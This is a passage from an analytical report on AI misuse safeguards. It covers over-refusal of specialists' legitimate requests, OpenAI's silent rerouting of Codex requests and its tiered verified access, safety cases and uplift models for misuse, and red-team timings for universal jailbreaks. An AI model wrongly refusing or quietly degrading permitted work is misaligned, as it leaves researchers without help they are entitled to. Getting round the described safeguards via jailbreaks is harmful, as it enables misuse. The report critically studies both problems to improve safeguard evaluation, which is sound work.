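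Both rates should be broken down by type of user, because an average can misrepresent specialists. The 2025 system barely raised refusals on ordinary conversations but wrongly flagged about a quarter of Sharma and colleagues' graduate-level chemistry questions. Even those questions are a poor substitute for what researchers ask. A better sample would be real requests from biologists, doctors and security engineers, labeled by people who know the field.

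The test also has to cover the product people use. Anthropic reports that its September model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it ran that test on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable. Counting only fallbacks to Opus can also miss refusals, because Anthropic's apps switch to Opus automatically, while the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason.

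Wrongful blocks also do different amounts of harm. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the system blocks harmless request $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i^F$ and $q_i^O$ be the value of Fable's answer and of what the user gets instead. The average loss over $N$ harmless requests is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,(q_i^F - q_i^O)$$

Suppose a system wrongly blocks 100 everyday questions, each with a loss of 0.01, and 10 research requests, each with a loss of 0.5. The total loss is 1 + 5 = 6. If an update removes 85 of the everyday blocks, the number of wrongful blocks falls by 77%, from 110 to 25, but the loss falls by only 14%, from 6 to 5.15. Experts could estimate the loss per request by comparing both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each, as Anthropic's scientists did with hypotheses.

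Logs leave out people who have given up. If the genomics researcher stops using Fable, the number of fallbacks goes down and the safeguard appears to have improved. A company could correct for this by asking a fixed group of researchers to submit the requests they would like to make, including those they expect the system to block.

Independent testing would make such figures more credible, but according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable because Anthropic's policy was to keep them for 30 days. An outside group could instead give Anthropic a sample of questions that it is willing to retire afterward, and publish both the wrongful refusal rate and the miss rate for the same version of the classifier.

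## OpenAI Codex: rerouted requests and verified access

OpenAI used a fallback for suspected cyber requests four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex, with classifiers that sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2. The system wrongly flagged some users, who could regain access to the new model by verifying their identity. OpenAI has since expanded this into a programme with several levels of access.

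### Flagging requests and accounts

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that the company held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

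OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, describes two further levels of monitoring. The first picks out cybersecurity questions, and the second judges whether they are safe to answer. OpenAI also tracked the risk of each account, so a user could lose access to the model even for unrelated work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the user could regain access by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's verification programme. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on single requests.

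Account-level checks are useful against attackers who keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in ten hours, and thezvi reports that it scored 0.778 on pass@200, meaning that at least one of 200 attempts worked for about 78% of the prohibited requests tested. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%, and an attacker whose account OpenAI closed after 20 attempts would succeed only 14% of the time. Real chances vary between requests. Attackers can also open new accounts, which is one reason to verify identities.

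Wrongful flags also add up over time. Suppose each user makes 1,000 harmless requests a month and the company restricts an account after five flags.

| User | Harmless requests flagged | Chance of at least one flag | Chance of at least five flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical programmer | 0.05% | 39% | 0.02% |
| Security engineer | 1% | almost 100% | 97% |

Requiring several flags protects the typical programmer but hardly helps the security engineer. The calculation also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. A programmer who spends a week on a login system might trigger the classifier repeatedly with the same harmless code, so the real risk for programmers would be higher than 0.02%.

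### The wrongful flags of February

*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes a Codex subscriber who noticed on 12 February that the tool had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response. The problem later returned even though the user had verified their identity. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained that false cybersecurity triggers were locking people out.

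Users had to investigate because Codex did not yet notify them everywhere when it rerouted their requests. OpenAI first added a notice to a test version of its command-line program and promised to add one to its other versions within days. It also asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command. The missing notices seem to have been an unfinished feature, whereas Anthropic had deliberately hidden Fable's limits on AI development. In both cases, users could get weaker answers without knowing why.

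Commenters attributed the episode to a bug, since fixed, that had mistakenly flagged some users for cyber abuse. It is unclear how many people were affected. OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic, but this was a forecast, and it included correct flags. The subscriber's log shows that GPT-5.2 answered, but not whether the cause was the bug or a classifier working as designed. The distinction matters because fixing a bug can restore access for everyone it affected, while a classifier that mistakes ordinary code for an attack needs new training examples or a different threshold.

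### How one user can cost a whole company its access

OpenAI enforces its rules differently through the API. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Further requests then return an error instead of an answer from a weaker model.

Many API customers are companies with users of their own. Suppose a company runs a coding assistant with 20,000 users and sends all their requests to OpenAI through one account. If 50 of the requests look like parts of an attack, OpenAI cannot tell whether they came from one person or from 50, so it may suspend the company's whole account.

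The company can reduce this risk by attaching a safety identifier to each request, a code that is different for every user. OpenAI can then suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. If each of the 20,000 users had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a suspension in a given month, the chance of at least one suspension would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

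That is the chance that the whole service loses access if it doesn't use identifiers, whereas with them only an average of two users a month would lose access. But the identifiers' reliability depends on the company that assigns them. If the coding assistant lets anyone open an account without checks, a suspended attacker can return under a new identifier.

For organisations with a zero data retention agreement, which limits what OpenAI stores, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. It probably relies more on immediate blocking for them because it has fewer logs to review later.

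An organisation can ask OpenAI's support team to restore its access before a seven-day restriction ends. The coding assistant could lose customers after even a few days without a model. A wrongful suspension can therefore do far more damage than a wrongful refusal, which is a good reason to have a person review the evidence before access is suspended.

### What a verified identity adds

Some cyber requests look the same whether they come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone planning a break-in. If people with the same purpose write similar requests, Bayes' rule shows what a classifier can learn from the text:

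$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid \text{text, user})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid \text{text, user})} = \frac{P(\text{text}\mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{text}\mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid \text{user})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid \text{user})}$$

When attackers and defenders are equally likely to write the text, the first fraction on the right is 1. No classifier can then tell them apart using the text alone, but information about the user can still help distinguish them.

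Suppose 5% of exploit requests from unverified users are malicious, compared with 0.05% of those from verified users. With the 1% blocking threshold from the Fable 5 example, the operator should refuse the unverified users and answer the verified ones, even if they send identical requests.

OpenAI allows customers to test only systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test, because a verified identity does not prove that the user has permission to attack a particular system. It also requires legal attestations and monitors what approved users do.

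### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6

By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered three levels of access: the standard model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised offensive testing. The leading companies' models still refused defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganised verified access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development.

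Blue removed the separate safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, but the model itself still refused many requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
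| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, removing the classifiers made almost no difference, and customers needed a differently trained model. The test does not cover the defensive tasks Blue is meant for, so it is not evidence that Blue fails at them. The figure for GPT-5.5-Cyber shows that even researchers with the highest level of access had been getting many refusals.

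The arrangement has become stricter with newer models. In the table, "reduced" means that OpenAI lets the model refuse fewer cyber requests.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Reduced only if the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced |
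| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

A Blue customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol therefore gets the standard safeguards back, although the customer's identity and work have not changed. A model update can thus undo verified access even when no classifier makes a mistake. Access probably doesn't carry over because someone misusing an approved account could do more damage with a stronger model. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the level above High, and requires that model's customers to register the internet addresses they will send requests from.

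GPT-6 Astra continues the account-level checks by applying a stricter setting to higher-risk accounts. Approved users still face some limits. When OpenAI started the programme, it prohibited stealing data, creating malware and unauthorised testing. Customers also may not build Daybreak into products for other people.

### How Anthropic's programmes differ

Anthropic runs two separate programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Under its July cyber rules, verified users could eventually be allowed to do penetration testing and write exploits, but not to engage in prohibited uses such as ransomware.

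Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in what they give approved customers. Anthropic removes some safeguards by offering Mythos in place of Fable, while OpenAI gives Red customers models with extra cyber training, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. An approved team may still need GPT-5.6 Sol as well, because GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to shorter, less detailed reports.

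Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, but the process Anthropic expanded in November for access to Mythos is for organisations. Biologists waited longer for access than security teams did. Anthropic's programme for life scientists enrolled its first participants by September, almost three months after Fable's launch, while OpenAI offered verification on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, a physical device needed to sign in. It may also ask about their work and skills. A programme for biologists would need different evidence. An identity document doesn't show whether a penetration tester has the necessary permission from the owner of a particular system, or whether a virologist has a suitable laboratory and the required institutional oversight.

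### Stolen accounts and insiders

Verification makes an approved account more valuable to a thief. In the earlier example, 0.05% of exploit requests from verified users were malicious. If thieves took over enough accounts to raise that share above 1%, the operator should stop answering verified users as well. With a more capable model, fewer stolen accounts would be enough.

A hardware key is a strong defence against someone who has stolen only a password. OpenAI at first planned to require keys for individual accounts from 1 September, but gave existing users until 1 October. Applicants must also turn on a setting that disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. Neither measure stops a dishonest employee, or an intruder who controls a computer where the user is already signed in.

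OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default in the Codex app, so a user has to turn them on before making a request. This limits the risk during unrelated work, though someone who steals an account can also turn them on. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that examines the coding agent's risky actions, such as sending credentials to an unknown destination. Users can change the rules it applies, so it protects better against the coding agent's mistakes than against a malicious user. OpenAI therefore still needs to monitor approved accounts.

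### Privacy and exclusion

In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user objected that OpenAI's identity check required a government document and a selfie video. Approval also does not give a customer zero data retention. A researcher may therefore have to disclose their identity and let OpenAI keep records of unpatched vulnerabilities. Someone who investigates a government's spyware could reasonably refuse, even if the programme is meant to support their work.

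Independent researchers can apply for Blue but not for Red. OpenAI makes a few exceptions but does not invite requests for them. A freelance penetration tester may therefore be unable to get the model designed for penetration testing, while a large company can. The restriction makes accounts easier to supervise, but it excludes people based on how they are employed rather than how dangerous they are.

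OpenAI's overview of the programme lists no nationality requirement, but researchers outside the United States have another reason for concern. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone because it could not check which users were foreign nationals. A company that had already collected identity documents might be able to keep serving Americans and cut off everyone else, which would make a government ban less disruptive in the United States and easier to enforce against foreign researchers.

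### The company as gatekeeper

One factor OpenAI considers is an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves much to the company's judgment. The Stack described GPT-5.6-Cyber as available only to "those in the inner circle". OpenAI says a purchase or contract cannot guarantee access. This is a useful limit on favouritism, but OpenAI still writes the rules, judges the applicants and handles complaints.

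An appeal to someone outside the company would reduce this conflict of interest. Outsiders would also need to know how many people apply, how many get approval and how long they wait, broken down by country and type of applicant. OpenAI says on its programme pages that approval is not automatic, but gives no enrolment figures or typical waiting times there.

How much a rejection hinders someone also depends on what other tools they can use. When OpenAI launched the programme in February, it expected many cyber-capable models to become widely available soon, including open-weight ones. As those models improve, a rejection will hinder both legitimate researchers and attackers less.

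## A safety case that has to be kept current

When the US government restricted Fable 5, nobody had agreed in advance how much a jailbreak must raise the risk before a company should withdraw a model. A safety case can include that threshold. The UK Ministry of Defence, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If a model isn't capable of causing serious harm, the developer can argue that it is safe for that reason. Otherwise the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, and a new jailbreak can quickly invalidate that argument.

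Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. They set out to show that an AI assistant does not raise expected harm above a chosen threshold. The argument rests on three claims:

1. The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route to large-scale harm.
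2. The safeguards keep this risk below the threshold, provided the developer keeps testing them and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The first claim would be hard to defend for the strongest cyber models of 2026, which could also help experienced criminals.

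### From testing time to expected harm

The developer gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests that an attacker on this route would need answered. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from an assistant without safeguards, and plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. Closing the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

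An "uplift model" then converts time into harm. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The expected annual harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

The developer calculates this with $p_{\text{none}}$ for a world without the assistant and with $p_{\text{post}}$ for the assistant with its safeguards. (The published formula for the first case contains the curve for an unguarded assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}$, which must be a misprint.) The difference is the uplift:

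$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The test results enter through $E(r)$, the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. If an attacker with an unguarded assistant would make $Q$ requests a day, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

With safeguards, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker can use two a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds a day and a half per answer, it takes 120. Suppose also that everyone who persists to the end succeeds, and that 90% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 4% for 120. With 100 attempts a year, the safeguards reduce annual successes from 90 to 4. If one of those 4 attackers would have succeeded without the assistant, the remaining uplift is $3D$ a year.

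Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can compensate with cautious estimates:

1. Success takes at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
5. Attackers send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant.
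6. They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and would gain little from more.

The sixth is doubtful because an attacker can save answers for later. Someone who finds a jailbreak on Monday could ask all 60 questions that day and use the answers over the following month, even if the company fixes the weakness on Tuesday. But some questions arise only after an earlier step has failed, so saved answers would not completely replace access to the assistant.

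### How repair time changes the estimate

Suppose someone leaks a universal jailbreak that raises the success rate from 4% to 90% until the company repairs the safeguard. If the jailbreak works for $d$ days, the expected number of successes that year is

$$S = 100\left(0.04 \times \frac{365-d}{365} + 0.90 \times \frac{d}{365}\right) \approx 4 + 0.24\,d$$

A 14-day repair gives about 7.3 successes and a one-day repair about 4.2. The last column of the table does not assume a fixed number of attempts, because a jailbreak posted on a public forum may attract people who would never have looked for one.

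| Days the jailbreak works | Successes, steady attempts | Successes, ten times as many attempts while it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 14 | 7.3 | 38 |
| 30 | 11.1 | 78 |

The days before anyone notices the jailbreak also count. One that circulates unnoticed for 20 days and takes a day to repair gives 8.9 successes, more than one that the company notices at once and repairs in 14 days. Successive leaks add to the total. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that a public universal jailbreak would be available at most one day in every five to ten. At that limit, this example would have about 13 to 21 successes a year.

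The formula treats each attempt as if it happened on a single day. Clymer and colleagues simulate longer attempts, in which an attacker keeps the progress made before the leak. If the jailbreak appears when an attacker is 60 days into the 120-day project, half the work remains, which would take 15 days without safeguards. A 14-day repair lets the attacker do almost all of that work at full speed and finish on day 78. With a one-day repair, the attacker finishes on day 117, assuming no stockpiling.

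In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the threshold three months after safeguards failed completely, so they judged a one-month limit for correcting the problem short enough. Their hypothetical developer also updates its classifiers every 24 hours, and has up to a month to correct the problem when those updates don't work. The three-month figure depends on the example's settings and on an attack that takes a long time. They leave open how to make a safety case for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

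### How well red-teamers represent attackers

Clymer and colleagues try to make the testers stronger than the novices they represent. The developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. No tester may own shares in the company, since a shareholder could profit if the model passes. The testers are allowed to attempt the easiest requests first, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets.

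A good team of testers can still underestimate the danger, because a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else found. Suppose a skilled tester needs 1,000 hours on average to find one, with search times following an exponential distribution. If 200 equally skilled people start searching independently at the same time, the first will succeed after five hours on average. Once that person posts the technique, others need much less skill to use it. The safety case therefore requires testing to continue after launch, when many more people are searching.

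Testers' access also affects the result. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its biology safeguards, versions of its models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. Ordinary attackers have none of these, so the institute's times may be shorter than those of an equally skilled outsider.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, four private red teams found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria, even though they could see which safeguard layer had blocked them. OpenAI's own searches, which could also use the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company added mitigations and kept testing them. A safety case based only on the four outside teams' results would have missed these weaknesses.

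### The UK institute's repeated tests

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards on successive models. In February 2025 it also published advice for developers, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including "maintenance safeguards" that keep the others effective over time.
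3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, with outsiders collecting or checking some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards.

The fourth and fifth steps make maintenance part of the decision to release. A developer with excellent test results but no plan for repeating the tests would not meet the standard.

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the UK government, the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, but every system tested remained vulnerable. Protection also varied by topic and company. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that safeguards against some less protected harms took about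 ten minutes to break. Recent models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours.

The 2026 results for GPT-5.5 come from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Those for Fable 5 come from SC Media, and those for GPT-5.6 come from a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent.

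| Model tested | Time needed | What the jailbreak achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 hours | Universal jailbreak for cyber requests |
| GPT-5.5 | About 6 hours | Answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied |
| Claude Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single messages about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 2 days | Harmful actions over several steps, but no complete long task |
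| GPT-5.6 | Hours, in some cases | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch |

These times do not form a trend. The institute developed a stronger automated attack in February, and it warned that its Fable 5 results were interim and did not measure how robust that model was compared with others. The drop from ten hours to six could reflect better attackers, weaker safeguards or chance. As of late October 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog listed no second trends report, so the 40-fold figure seems to be its latest published comparison between model generations.

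In the uplift model, a universal jailbreak means later requests take almost no extra effort, so an attacker as skilled as the institute's team would spend about six hours once instead of a day and a half on every answer. The 30-day project would take less than one extra working day, and the safeguards would stop almost nobody. A novice who was 100 times slower would need 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days. The protection therefore comes mostly from the novice's lack of skill, from account bans and from repairs that make the attacker start again. The institute's times do not show how much slower a novice would be, and a leaked jailbreak would remove that difference.

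Jailbreak costs are easier to compare across models when one group tests them all in the same way, as the research organisation FAR.AI did in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's attacks found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Clymer and colleagues' novice can have up to $30,000, so even the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that such a person would fail.

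### Who estimates the attempts

Red-teaming provides only $E(r)$. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the time attackers would spend, their chance of success without AI, and the damage. For rare crimes such as biological attacks, they have few past cases to learn from. A company's logs are incomplete because they do not identify the attackers it missed.

If the true number of attempts is 1,000 a year instead of 100, all the success figures above are ten times too low, but the 14-day repair still produces about 1.7 times as many successes as the one-day repair. The model is therefore more useful for comparing responses than for proving that the total risk is acceptable.

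Developers can choose cautious estimates, but the caution compounds. Tripling the estimates of both the number of attempts and the damage per success makes the estimated harm nine times as large. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. But a company that cannot release a model until its estimate falls below a threshold has an incentive to choose low estimates. Outside experts could reduce this conflict of interest by setting a range for each estimate before they see the red-team results. The company could then publish the result for both ends of each range.

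### When to restrict or withdraw a model

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer does not release a model if the estimated risk is above the threshold. After launch, the developer keeps testing and must improve the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate crosses the threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a jailbreak bounty as one source of continuous evidence. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised automated red-teaming throughout deployment, and said it would reproduce, mitigate and retest reported jailbreaks.

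A developer can turn the threshold into a deadline for fixing jailbreaks. Suppose the developer in the running example accepts at most ten expected successes a year. Its safeguards already allow four, and each day with a working jailbreak adds about 0.24, so the limit is about 25 such days a year. If the developer discovers that a jailbreak has been circulating for 15 days, it has about ten days left. It should restrict access immediately if it does not expect to have a tested repair within that time.

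The deadline should be shorter if attempts are rising. If one success could be catastrophic within days, the deadline should not apply, and a confirmed jailbreak has to be the trigger instead.

If the Amazon bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, as Anthropic maintains, this rule would not have required the company to withdraw Fable 5 over it. A safety case could settle such disputes faster by specifying in advance who tests whether a technique unlocks stronger abilities, and what happens to access in the meantime.

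### What the law requires after release

In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for the most capable models. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The commitments cover a model's whole life, including after release. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, signatories must run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, monitor the model once it is on the market, and repeat the full risk assessment before updating their report on the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that they must repeat the risk process before a significant model update, and track and report serious incidents.

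California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, as Brookings notes, to review it every year. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

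The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the incidents a company must report, which include a catastrophic risk that has materialised and model tampering that causes serious harm, but not a jailbreak. A company that discovered a leaked universal jailbreak before anyone had used it to cause serious harm would apparently not have to report it. The company might not have to publish a new report either, because the leak weakens the safeguards without modifying the model. The EU code's monitoring duty suits this case better, since it applies even when the company has changed nothing.

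An annual review is also much too slow for repairing jailbroken safeguards. In the running example, a jailbreak that worked for a whole year would lead to 90 successes. Neither the California law nor the EU code sets a general deadline for these repairs. But SB 53 requires large developers to implement the frameworks they publish, so a large developer that included a maximum repair time in its framework would probably be legally required to meet it.
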